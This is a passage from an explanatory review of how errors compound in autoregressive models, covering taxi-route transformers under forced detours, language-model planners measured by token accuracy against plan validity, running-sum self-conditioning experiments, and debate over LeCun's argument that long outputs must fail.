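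The gains were larger on random walks. Teoh and colleagues trained narrower models than the original and made six passes through the data instead of one. They compared four training methods, including their own next-latent prediction. All four models scored 100% on the next-token test, and between 97.0% and 98.7% of their routes were valid on unfamiliar pairs of start and destination. When random detours replaced 75% of turns, next-token training gave 85% valid routes, while next-latent and multi-token prediction both gave 95%, a difference that could not be seen in the next-token scores.

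The model trained on random walks copes best with detours, but it also learns from them to take routes that are valid but needlessly long. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) studied the original random-walk model on trips of 10 to 25 moves. When the model reached the destination, its route was on average 3.7 times as long as the shortest one. Adjusting one direction in the model's internal activity cut this to 1.26 times, but the share of rides that ended at the destination fell from 94.7% to 88.6%.

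### Why the random-walk model gets lost

Beckmann and colleagues dispute the claim that the random-walk model learned an incoherent map. They found a distinct pattern of internal activity for each intersection, and for 99.6% of intersections they could use these patterns to identify the taxi's position at least 90% of the time. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal state could also identify where a legal turn would lead in 89.2% of cases at intersections left out of the classifiers' training.

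To check that the model uses these patterns, the researchers edited its internal activity so that the taxi appeared to be at a different intersection, one move from the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model then chose the correct turn from there in more than half of the trials. The model's internal map was therefore much better than the map drawn from its routes.

They argue that the model has learned the street map well but sometimes loses track of the taxi's position. It packs the patterns for about 4,500 intersections into a small part of its internal representation, so the patterns overlap. If the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi actually is.

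Many of these slips are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. If the model mistakes one such intersection for another, its next turn is still legal, so the next-token test counts the slip as a success, and the model can use its record of recent positions to correct the mistake.

The signal becomes especially weak when the taxi has already made many turns but is still far from its destination, which rarely happens in training. To see how detours contribute to this, Beckmann and colleagues ran 10,000 rides with adversarial detours at a rate of 75%. The model stopped at the destination on 63.6% of rides, made an illegal move on 25.6% and stopped somewhere else on 10.7%. Individual forced turns did not noticeably weaken the signal. But repeated detours kept pushing the taxi away from its destination, so in 32.3% of the situations the model faced,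 the taxi had made at least 40 turns and had at least 20 to go, compared with 0.4% in ordinary held-out rides.

In a separate run of 1,000 rides, the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move. The success rate rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, eliminating about a quarter of the failures. Restoring the signal just before an illegal move also made that move less likely in every category of failure they examined. These experiments show that losing track of position causes some of the failures, but most remained even when the signal was strengthened after every move.

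The diagnosis does not extend to the two models trained on shortest paths. Using the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position at only 12.7% of intersections for the shortest-path model and 17.1% for the noisy version. Only about one intersection in six was a place where editing the position redirected these models in more than half of the trials. Under heavy adversarial detours, their success rates were 0.0% and 0.2%. The original conclusion that the models lack a coherent map fits these two much better.

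A model can get a low compression score even when it has the correct position. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, including 94 pairs that failed the compression test. In every pair, the model had the correct position at the end of both routes. The errors came later, during the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 98.3% to 16.7%.

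A high compression score can also mislead. Early in its training, another model scored 40.4% on compression when only 1.8% of its rides stayed on real streets, because it accepted the same wrong continuations after the two routes being compared. The score also doesn't reliably predict how well a model handles detours. Teoh and colleagues tested a variant of multi-token prediction that scored 32% on compression and 87% under detours, while next-token training scored 65% and 85%.

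### How realistic forced detours are

No taxi passenger overrules three turns out of four and always picks the least likely alternative, so the random-walk model's failures at that rate help researchers find its weak points but do not show how often it would fail in use. A 1% detour rate is more realistic. It means roughly one detour in every three shortest-path rides, which closed streets or missed turns could cause, and it caused about 30% of the shortest-path model's rides to fail.

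Even with a realistic rate of detours, the test leaves out one way a navigation system could recover. The test adds the forced turn to the model's history as if the model had chosen it, with no sign that a street is closed. A real system could instead make a new request from the taxi's current position, and the models handle ordinary requests like that well. The test measures how well a model continues from an unusual history, so its results apply most directly to systems that cannot restart in this way.

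Forced detours also differ from a model's own mistakes because the replacement turns are legal and chosen by the experimenters. The failures that follow are evidence of distribution shift, but they do not show that small errors build up when the model generates a route without detours. Without detours, the same models completed 96% to 99% of routes from their own output.

The models also failed more often when the trips changed, even without forced turns. To draw the implied maps, Vafa and colleagues chose pairs of intersections at random instead of using the training mix of trips. On these trips, the share of valid routes fell from over 95% to between 65% and 80%. For the random-walk model, Beckmann and colleagues found that the typical distance to the destination had risen from 9 moves to 32. A user could cause that change by asking for a longer trip.

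## Language models trained to write plans: token accuracy against plan validity

*Symbolic planning* works out sequences of actions from explicit rules, and an action can change which actions are possible later. A *state* is the set of facts that hold at a given moment, such as "block C is on block A". Each action has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before an agent can take it, and *effects*, the facts it adds and deletes. *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (Fritzsche, Gestrin and Seipp, 2026) defines action a as applicable in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, and the resulting state as s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a). A plan is valid if every action is applicable when it is taken and the final state contains all the goal facts.

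Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A *domain* defines the types of action, and a problem adds the objects, the starting state and the goal. A program called a *validator* executes a plan one action at a time, checking the preconditions at each step and the goal at the end. Most of the studies below use a validator called VAL, which accepts any plan that works, so it measures task success rather than exact match.

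Blocksworld is a standard domain in which a robot arm moves one block at a time. Suppose blocks A and B are on the table, block C is on A, and the goal is to put A on B. The table below shows a correct four-step plan and the same plan with one wrong token.

| Correct plan | Plan with one wrong token | Why the action fails |
|---|---|---|
| unstack C A | unstack C B | C is on A, not on B |
| put-down C | put-down C | The arm is not holding C |
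| pick-up A | pick-up A | C is still on top of A |
| stack A B | stack A B | The arm is not holding A |

If each word is one token, a model that makes only this mistake has a teacher-forced accuracy of 90%, but VAL rejects the plan at the first action. Even if a simulator skipped failed actions, none of the four actions would be applicable.

Some wrong actions are legal but make a later step in the plan impossible. If the arm stacks C on B instead of putting it on the table, it can still pick up A, but it can't then place A on B because C is in the way.

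### Token accuracy rises first

In *A Framework for Neurosymbolic Robot Action Planning using Large Language Models*, Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni (2023) tracked token accuracy and plan validity while training Teriyaki, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, a language model that is now outdated. Teriyaki plans how a robot should bend a jointed object into a given shape. Rotating one link also rotates every link beyond it, so an action can change joints that it does not name.

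Probe, a conventional planner that finds plans by search, solved 8,000 training problems. Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni saved copies of the model after 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 examples. They compared the model's teacher-forced token accuracy on held-out problems with the share of 876 held-out problems for which it wrote a valid plan.

Token accuracy was already very high after 500 training examples, but plan validity rose much more slowly. After 1,000 examples, validity was still below the 32.5% that GPT-3 reached with equally little training on a second version of the task. Validity reached 95% after 8,000 examples. The model trained on 500 examples often wrote actions that looked sensible but didn't account for how an earlier rotation had moved other joints, so a later action's preconditions failed.

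The format of the plans helps explain the gap. Every line begins with a timestamp that rises by a fixed amount and contains brackets and a long action name, so many tokens follow automatically from earlier ones, like the later nodes of a path-star route. The gap also depends on plan length. Teriyaki's plans averaged 11 actions, or 110 tokens if each action took ten. At that length, if errors were independent, raising token accuracy from 99% to 99.95% would raise the share of flawless plans from 33% to 95%.

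Token accuracy also penalises valid plans that differ from the reference. In the second version of the task, where the robot had to plan individual movements instead of ready-made combinations, Teriyaki's plans averaged 19.2 actions and Probe's 22.1, so some of Teriyaki's must have differed from Probe's. On 1,000 new test problems for each version, Teriyaki's plans were valid 95.5% of the time in the first version and 94.0% in the second, while Probe solved 98.6% of each set.

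Prior training on a similar task greatly increased plan validity. With 1,000 examples of the second version, plain GPT-3 reached 32.5% validity, while the model already trained on the first version reached 95.2%.

### Familiar and unfamiliar domains

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, tested whether planning skill carries over to domains with different rules. They generated 40,000 solved problems, 4,000 from each of ten domains, and fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on four-fifths of them. The input included the domain's rules, so the model had the information it needed to plan in a new domain.

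On 1,000 new problems from the ten familiar domains, 82.9% of the model's plans were valid. Validity by domain ranged from 100% in two domains to 16% in one that involves scheduling satellites. On 500 problems from two unfamiliar domains, the model produced no valid plans.

Broken preconditions were fairly rare in the unfamiliar domains. The model wrote correct PDDL and gave its actions the right kinds of objects, but it repeated itself or chose actions that brought it no closer to the goal. A test that only checked whether each action was legal, like the next-token test for taxi routes, would have missed most of these failures.

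The two tests differed in domain, but the model worked from its own output in both, so the drop from 82.9% to zero is not evidence of exposure bias.

In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026) found a similar collapse when they supplied the correct state. Their system, EmbedPlan, predicts the state an action will produce and leaves the choice of action to a separate search program. A language model turns descriptions of the state and the action into lists of numbers. A small trained network uses these to predict the list for the next state, and the system ranks 128 candidate states by how closely they match the prediction.

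The network ranked the true next state among its top five candidates 99.7% of the time when tested on new transitions from problems it had seen in training. This fell to 54.6% on new problems in the same domain and 6.6% in new domains, where guessing would give 3.9%. The 54.6% figure comes from a harder test, because all the wrong candidates belonged to the same problem. But the drop in new domains occurred on single predictions from the true state, so accumulated errors did not contribute to it.

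### Rewarding valid plans

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to match the tokens of one reference plan. Belcamino and colleagues also tried training a model on the results of checking its own plans with VAL. The model wrote several plans for each problem. A valid plan earned 1 point, a well-formed plan that missed the goal earned 0.1, and a plan that broke a precondition lost 0.1.

The starting model had made one pass through the training data, using a plan format without timestamps or brackets, and had reached 51.9% validity in familiar domains. Half a pass with the new reward raised this to 80.1%, and a full pass gave 78.1%. Three passes of ordinary training in the same format reached only 72.2%. However, each pass with VAL took about five times as long, and the results varied by domain. Training with the new reward gave much higher validity than three ordinary passes in Blocksworld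 (92% against 4%) but much lower validity in a car-parking domain (14% against 62%). These figures come from single runs with 100 test problems per domain.

Validity in the two unfamiliar domains stayed at zero with this reward, but a different reward helped in an earlier experiment. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on eight domains, and it too wrote no valid plans in two unfamiliar ones. They then trained it further on a small set of longer problems from the familiar domains, giving valid plans full marks and invalid ones partial credit for the longest unbroken run of actions they shared with the reference plan. Validity in the unfamiliar domains rose from zero to 12.5%.

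Their other experiments show that executability can be a poor indicator of success. One version of the model was trained with the order of the problem descriptions shuffled, and it wrote out the preconditions and effects of each action as it planned. In the unfamiliar domains, all its plans were executable, but none reached the goal.

### Supplying part of the correct plan

Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn trained their model on plans of 3 to 16 actions and tested it on problems that needed 17 to 32. Average validity fell from 99.3% to 34.8%, and in Blocksworld it fell from 98.5% to 13.5%.

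They then gave the model the first 15 actions of a correct plan for each long problem and had it finish the plan, so the number of remaining actions was within or close to the range in its training data. The version that improved most wrote notes on the goal, preconditions and effects as it planned. The share of its plans that were valid rose from 23.8% to 54.2%, the highest of any version they compared.

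Even this version failed on nearly half the problems after 15 correct actions, and earlier mistakes can't explain those failures. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn suggest that the model still had trouble working out the current state from past actions. The improvement has several possible causes, because supplying 15 actions removes 15 opportunities to make a mistake as well as any effect those mistakes would have had on later steps.

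### Feeding predicted states back in

Shlomi and colleagues isolated the effect of a model's own history more cleanly. They kept the trained network, test sequences and pool of 1,000 candidate states the same and changed only the input to each step after the first.

In one condition, the network received the true current state, as in teacher forcing. In another, it received its own raw prediction, a list of numbers that might not match any real state. The third condition, *snapping*, replaced each prediction with the closest real state in the pool, even if that state was the wrong one. The table shows how often the system ranked the true next state first in Ferry, a domain where a boat carries one car at a time.

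| Step | Test sequences | True state supplied | Snapped prediction | Raw prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| 2 | 300 | 96.3% | 94.4% | 52.4% |
| 3 | 57 | 94.2% | 92.4% | 20.9% |
| 4 | 7 | 96.7% | 93.3% | 10.3% |

All three conditions start from the true state, so their results are the same at step one. After that, the raw predictions no longer resemble the inputs the network received in training. The cosine similarity between the raw prediction and the nearest real state (where 1 means they point in the same direction) was 0.83 after one step and about 0.55 in later steps. Snapping keeps the input similar to those seen in training, even when the state is wrong.

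The fall from 96.3% to 52.4% at step two directly measures exposure bias, because the two conditions differ only in the source of the input. The pattern also appeared in two other domains. In Logistics, where trucks and aircraft deliver packages, accuracy averaged over all steps was 74.9% with the true state, 69.0% with snapping and 40.0% with raw predictions. In Blocksworld, the figures were 80.3%, 78.4% and 59.6%.

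The evidence for snapping covers only very short plans on familiar problems. Only seven Ferry sequences reached a fourth step, and the candidate pool always contained the true next state. A planner working on a new problem might have no such pool.

A language model that writes plans as text chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary, which in effect snaps its output to a valid token. Its input therefore can't drift into meaningless numbers, but a series of ordinary tokens can still describe a situation that never occurred in training.

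Errors can also spoil whole plans even when the true state is available at every step. On new plans for familiar problems, Shlomi and colleagues found the true next state among the top five candidates 51.2% of the time, but only 22.6% of plans passed this test at every step. Step accuracy was similar in Logistics (52.8%) and in Grid (55.0%), where a robot carries keys through locked cells, but only 14.1% of Logistics plans passed at every step, compared with 37.4% of Grid plans. Plan length or the way errors cluster could explain the difference.

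### Filtering actions and re-supplying the state

A simulator can help a planning model without searching for a plan itself. Fritzsche and colleagues trained small transformers on four domains and compared three ways of generating plans from the same trained model. The simplest, greedy generation, doesn't use the simulator. *Applicability filtering* blocks any token that can't lead to an applicable action. The third method also filters actions, but after each action it updates the state in the simulator and gives the model a new problem that starts from that state, so the model's input no longer includes its earlier actions and it doesn't have to work out their effects.

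Filtering made a large difference on problems slightly bigger than those in training. In one domain, the plan-writing model solved 17% of problems with greedy generation and 100% with filtering. The filter may not account for all of this improvement, because the simulator also ended each plan as soon as it reached the goal, while under greedy generation the model had to end the plan itself.

On much larger problems, greedy generation solved 7% in one domain and none in the other three. Filtering raised the first domain to 13% and two of the others to 15% each. Re-supplying the state raised those two to 79% and 64%, but reduced the first to zero. No method solved any of the larger Logistics problems.

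The two large gains suggest that the model could often choose a good action when it had the current state, but not when it had to infer that state from a long plan. Re-supplying the state also keeps the history short, so the gains don't isolate the effect of the model's own mistakes. The model might also have struggled after a long sequence of correct actions.

Removing the history can also do harm. When Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni restarted Teriyaki after every action, it easily fell into loops, centring the object on one joint and then on another. Each action was reasonable on its own, but the model had no record of what it had just done. Filtering can't prevent such loops, because every action in them is legal. Fritzsche and colleagues also retrained an older transformer planner, PlanGPT, for comparison. On problems of familiar size, it did worse in all four domains when they re-supplied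 the state than when they only filtered its actions.

### Detecting errors and starting again

Teriyaki's robot avoids these loops by replanning only when something goes wrong. It starts acting while the model is still writing the rest of the plan. Before each action, a monitoring program uses VAL to check the action's preconditions against the latest observed state. If the check fails or someone has changed the goal, the program discards the remaining actions and the model plans again from the current state. Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni found that starting early cut the average wait by about 61% compared with Probe, but they did not measure how many failed plans replanning would fix.

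A monitor of this kind can't detect legal actions that make no progress toward the goal, which were the main problem in the unfamiliar domains. Restarting may also not help if the model uses greedy decoding, as Teriyaki did. If the plan's first action fails the check, the state has not changed, so the model will receive the same input and write the same plan. A restart helps only if the situation has changed or the system can produce a different plan.

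Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn tried training models to detect their own errors. They inserted a later action too early in a correct plan, then added a marker meaning "wrong" and the correct action. The trained models detected wrong steps well. In the best case, 90.5% of the steps they flagged were wrong, and they flagged 99.2% of all wrong steps.

Error training did not produce more valid plans. On long problems, adding it to a model trained on shuffled descriptions changed validity from 35.0% to 32.6%, and the model with the best error-detection scores reached only 25.9%. A model can recognise that an action is wrong without knowing which one is right. The artificial errors may also have been easier to spot than a model's natural ones, since each was an action from the correct plan put in the wrong place.

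### Reading one instruction at a time

In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) achieved success rates above 99% on new Blocksworld problems by changing what the model reads at each step. Their system, Chain of Computation, stores its work in an external memory divided into blocks. A small transformer reads one block, which holds an instruction and everything needed to carry it out. It then writes the resulting actions and the next instructions to memory, along with a *pointer*, a number that identifies the block to read next.

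The system also scored above 99% on the pancake puzzle, in which the goal is to sort a stack of pancakes by repeatedly flipping some number of them from the top. In each round, the model reads the current order and the target order. It finds the largest pancake that is out of place, flips it to the top and then flips it into position. It writes out the new order after each flip, and the order at the end of the round becomes part of the next instruction.

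Futuhi and Sturtevant trained the model with ordinary next-token prediction on separate pairs of instructions and correct outputs. In use, the model works from instructions it wrote itself, so the high success rates come from real rollouts. These results show that a model trained only on correct histories can plan reliably when each input is complete, short and similar to the training examples. However, the researchers had to supply a working procedure for each domain and trained the model to carry it out. Their Blocksworld procedure, for example, first moves every block to the table and then builds the required stacks.

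Results were weaker on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The system solved 92% of puzzles with 1 to 15 disks. Most failures came from arithmetic with numbers it had not seen in training. Futuhi and Sturtevant then replaced the pointers with a stack of instructions, so that the model always read the top instruction. With this change, the system solved puzzles with up to 20 disks.

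A 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 1,048,575 moves. If errors were independent, a model would need a per-move error rate below about one in 1.5 million to have an even chance of finishing. But the same instructions recur throughout the solution. With 20 disks and six ways to choose a starting peg and a destination, there are only 120 instructions to move a single disk and 120 to move a stack of a given height. Under greedy decoding, a model that handles all 240 correctly will handle them correctly every time.

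## Running sums over many turns: accuracy falls after a model's own mistakes

Futuhi and Sturtevant kept every input short, so their model never had to work from a long record of its own output. Sinha and colleagues instead had a language model keep a running sum over a long conversation, with each of its answers remaining in the input.

The model first receives a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user names one word, and the model must look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with only the new total. The dictionary contains all the knowledge the task needs and the user's words supply the plan, so the model only has to carry it out.

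Sinha and colleagues ran 100 conversations with each of seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its conversations. A model with a constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would fail about as often over 15 turns.

The models stayed almost perfect over long conversations when they did only lookups or only additions, so neither operation alone explains the drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell slowly when the models were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total. It fell fastest when they also had to look up each number.

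### One short run by hand

The table shows an invented five-turn run in which the model makes one mistake, at the third turn.

| Turn | Word and its number | True total | Model's answer | Is this update right? | Is every answer right so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm, 88 | 88 | 88 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | coach, −31 | 57 | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | could, 25 | 82 | 72 | No | No |
| 4 | cable, −32 | 50 | 40 | Yes | No |
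| 5 | fault, −19 | 31 | 21 | Yes | No |

*Turn accuracy* is the share of updates that are right given the model's own previous total. At turn four the model correctly subtracts 32 from 72, so the update counts as right even though the total is wrong. Turn accuracy in this run is 80%. *Task accuracy* is the share of runs with no mistake up to a given turn, so this run counts as a failure from turn three on.

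Turn accuracy resembles a teacher-forced score because a mistake loses only the point for that turn and does not automatically make later turns count as wrong. But the inputs differ. At turn four, the model's history contains its own wrong total, 72, whereas under teacher forcing it would contain the correct total, 82.

### Editing the chat history

In the experiments, turn accuracy fell as the conversations went on. One possible reason is that models get worse as their input gets longer, whatever it contains. Another is *self-conditioning*, where a model is more likely to err when its input contains its own earlier errors. An ordinary rollout cannot separate the two effects, because the history usually gets longer and accumulates mistakes at the same time.

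To separate the effect of earlier errors from the effect of conversation length, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format. They chose what fraction of these would be wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers are right, any fall in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from the length of the conversation. When the researchers raise the error rate and keep the length the same, any further fall must come from the errors.

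Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at turn 1 even with a perfect history, and it fell further as the history contained more errors. A test on reference histories covers only error-free histories. It can measure how much accuracy falls with length, but two models with the same score could respond quite differently to a history full of mistakes.

Two later papers report similar results. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) describes the same kind of intervention on models' long written answers, and both the length and the correctness of the earlier text again affected later accuracy. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares accuracy on the same problems with and without earlier mistakes in the conversation. GPT-4.1's accuracy on each problem without earlier mistakes was only weakly correlated with its accuracy after two mistakes (0.13). For Gemini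 2.5 Pro the correlation was 0.73, so testing without earlier mistakes was a much better guide to that model's accuracy after them.

Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B fails so early, though, because it affects only the steps after the first mistake. Task accuracy, like exact match, depends only on the steps up to that mistake, so the models were already making too many errors on correct histories.

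### Errors that persist without causing new ones

A total can also stay wrong indefinitely even if every later update is right, as in the table. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) studied this with Qwen3-8B on a 400-step bookkeeping task. In each answer, the model had to include a count of the records processed so far, raising it by one at every step. It never got the count wrong in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps.

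Serval then changed one of the model's own answers, at about step 100, so that its count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs the model continued from the false number. Each update was still correct, because the model was adding one to what it had written, so this was not self-conditioning. When a reminder of the true count preceded every later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

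The perfect record also depended on keeping irrelevant text out of the conversation. When Serval put a block of it before each message, the count went wrong at some point in every run, while errors on the other parts of each record changed little. In a separate test with irrelevant text, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs without reminders and in none with them. The reminders came from a program that had the correct count. This is easy to arrange for a counter but may be impossible for a model's understanding of a complicated project.

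### Larger models and models that reason first

Larger models kept the running sum correct for more turns. Three very large models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as Sinha and colleagues added errors to the history. Size had therefore largely removed the effect of length over 100 turns, but not self-conditioning.

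The researchers suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in a prompt. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, so after a prompt with correct solutions, it is likely to produce another correct one. In the same way, a conversation in which the assistant often gets sums wrong makes another wrong sum more likely.

Qwen3 models that write out private reasoning before each answer did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. First, reinforcement learning, which rewards these models for correct results, may have made them less likely to continue the pattern. Second, the system deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

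Simpler remedies worked less well. Asking models to check their previous total before each update helped some of them at first, but the checks used up the available input and sometimes contained mistakes. Showing the model only its most recent turns did help. This works for a running sum because the last total contains everything the next step needs from earlier turns, but a step in a longer plan may depend on something from much earlier.

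Reasoning doesn't protect models in every setting. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each solution, and asked for a new one. On ten hard problems from a 2024 American school mathematics competition, one wrong solution cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65% to 41%. It cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI, from 52% to 18%. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed on these problems (89% to 88%) but fell from 88% to 82% on 13 problems from the following year. Accuracy still dropped on most tasks when models were told that the solution was wrong.

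The two results are compatible. To update a running sum, a model needs only the total from its old answers, but a failed solution to the same problem offers a whole line of reasoning to copy. Cheng and colleagues found that models shown wrong solutions to an arithmetic puzzle wrote new ones that resembled them in structure more than solutions written from scratch did. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own work, its accuracy fell, while the accuracy of a majority vote over separate attempts rose.

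### How far newer models get

In 2025, Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 reached no more than six. All these models now have successors. The measure also has a weakness, because a transformer could in principle learn to add a list of numbers in parallel instead of step by step.

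Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, used a task that does not allow this shortcut. They had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that scrambles data into a fixed-length code, through 196 calls to simple tools. Each call depended on earlier results, which the model had to copy forward exactly. Most completed runs produced the right code, which would require an error rate below about 0.35% per call if errors were independent.

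Frontier models still do worse on some longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for simulated three-dimensional scenes, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was roughly a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it worked through OpenAI's coding tool. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a similar weakness in conversations. When a user spread a request over several messages instead of sending it all at once, newer models lost up to 33% accuracy, compared with 39% for older models.

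Neither result shows that self-conditioning is the cause, because longer scenes also require more work and a scattered request gives the model less information at the start. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) argues that any decline with task length is evidence about how a system will perform in use, but not about why it fails.

### LeCun's argument that long outputs must fail

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that autoregressive language models, which generate each token from the tokens before it, are "doomed". He imagined all the correct answers to a question as a tree, with a branch wherever an answer could continue in more than one way. Each new token has some probability e of leaving the tree, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. This is the same formula as p^H, and it approaches zero as n grows. On this view, training can reduce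 e but not to zero. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes his slide, which includes the condition "assuming independence of errors" and describes the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

A similar worry applies to *behaviour cloning*, in which a model learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions. A model trained only on correct behaviour has no examples of how to recover from a mistake.

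The running-sum experiment supports part of the argument. Small errors did ruin long tasks, and a history of errors led to more of them, which is worse than if errors were independent. But the formula also requires the error rate on correct histories to stay above some fixed level, and the argument gives no reason to expect any particular level. GPT-5 failed on 20% of runs of 2,176 additions, which would mean about one error per 10,000 additions if errors were independent. The argument therefore can't be used to set a practical limit on task length without measuring e.

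The formula also assumes that a mistake is permanent. This is true under LeCun's definition, because a token leaves the tree only if no correct answer can follow it. But if a model can write "that is wrong" and start again, many mistakes stay inside the tree, and e must include only those the model never repairs. In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recalls that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, and that the interviewer asked whether a model might correct itself.

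The ability to recover from mistakes greatly affects a model's accuracy over many steps. Suppose a model on the right track goes wrong with probability 1% at each step, and a model on the wrong track recovers with probability 20%. Over a long run, it will be on the right track about 95% of the time (0.20/(0.20 + 0.01)). Without recovery, the probability that it is still on the right track after 200 steps is only 13%. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra and treats the dispute as an empirical one about whether errors in real systems, especially those with a program checking the output, are independent and permanent.

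The evidence on whether models recover from their mistakes is mixed. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), concludes that models do not reliably improve their reasoning through self-correction without outside feedback. The failed checks in the running-sum experiment and the declining revisions by GPT-OSS-20B fit that conclusion. A compiler error or a failed test gives a model better grounds for revising its work than rereading its own answer does.

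A related argument is that long outputs drift away from the training data. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* agrees that they become unlike anything in the training set but denies that this makes them false or incoherent. The planning results support both sides, because some models failed completely in unfamiliar domains while the random-walk taxi model performed well on routes that were not in its training data.

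### If only a few tokens matter

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to giving every token the same error rate. They divide an output of n tokens into k *key tokens*, which depend on distant context or settle something important, and the rest, which grammar and nearby words largely determine. Their formula is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

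where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non, the rate on the others, approaches zero as context builds up. They cite studies that put the share of key tokens at about 5% to 10%.

Concentrating errors in a few key tokens makes little difference by itself. Suppose an output has 100 tokens and an average error rate of 1%. If every token has the same error rate, the chance of a perfect output is 36.6%. If 10 key tokens each have a 10% error rate and the rest have none, it is 34.9%. For longer outputs, the chance depends on how many key tokens they contain, as the table shows for 1,000 tokens.

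| Assumption | Key tokens in 1,000 | Chance of a perfect output |
|---|---|---|
| Every token has a 1% error rate | None singled out | 0.0043% |
| Key tokens stay at 10% of the output | 100 | 0.0027% |
| Key tokens grow with the square root of length | 32 | 3.4% |
| The number of key tokens stays the same | 10 | 34.9% |

Arbuzov and colleagues expect the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the output, and perhaps to stop growing. They present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on a single benchmark. The measured shares of 5% to 10% do not support this hypothesis on their own, because accuracy would still decay exponentially if the share stayed constant.

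Whether the hypothesis holds depends on the task. A path-star route has one decision no matter how long its arms are, so it fits the last row. In the running sum, each turn requires another lookup and another addition, so the model's chances to make a mistake grow with the number of turns. Many plans probably fall in between, with long routine stretches separated by decisions.

The kind of mistake can also change as tasks get longer. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by agents based on GPT-5 and Claude models, and used a language model to classify the failures. Planning errors and forgotten information became dominant in longer tasks. A single error rate measured on short tasks would not show that change.

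### Cleaning the record when the world still contains the error

The running sum exists only in the conversation, so if a researcher corrects the last total, nothing else needs fixing. An agent that books rooms or edits files also changes things outside the conversation, and correcting the conversation history does not undo those changes.

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in agents by reading annotated failures from three benchmarks. They judged that roughly 20% of failures in one benchmark and 48% in another resembled it. In these failures, agents repeated earlier mistakes until they ran out of options. The labels are subjective and come from failed runs, but they suggest that removing old errors from an agent's history might help.

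*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by separating the *record*, which is everything the agent can read about its past actions, from the *world* those actions changed. In the first experiment, agents filled in grids such as weekly plans, choosing a meal or a venue for each square. The researchers stopped 319 runs after an agent had entered a wrong value. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then continued from the same point with different versions of the record. The researchers measured the share of the next few unfinished squares, usually including the wrong one, that ended up correct.

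With the original record, the models got 50% right. Adding a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised this to 66%, while an empty note of the same length gave 51%. Rewriting the record so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value in the first place lowered the share to 44%. The wrong value was still in the world, but nothing in the record now gave the models a reason to go back to it.

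Both the note and the rewritten record contained the right answer, so seeing it did not help by itself. The researchers can't fully explain the loss. More of it came from other squares than from the rewritten one, and the note differed from the rewritten record in several ways besides being true. For example, it came from the user and made clear that work remained.

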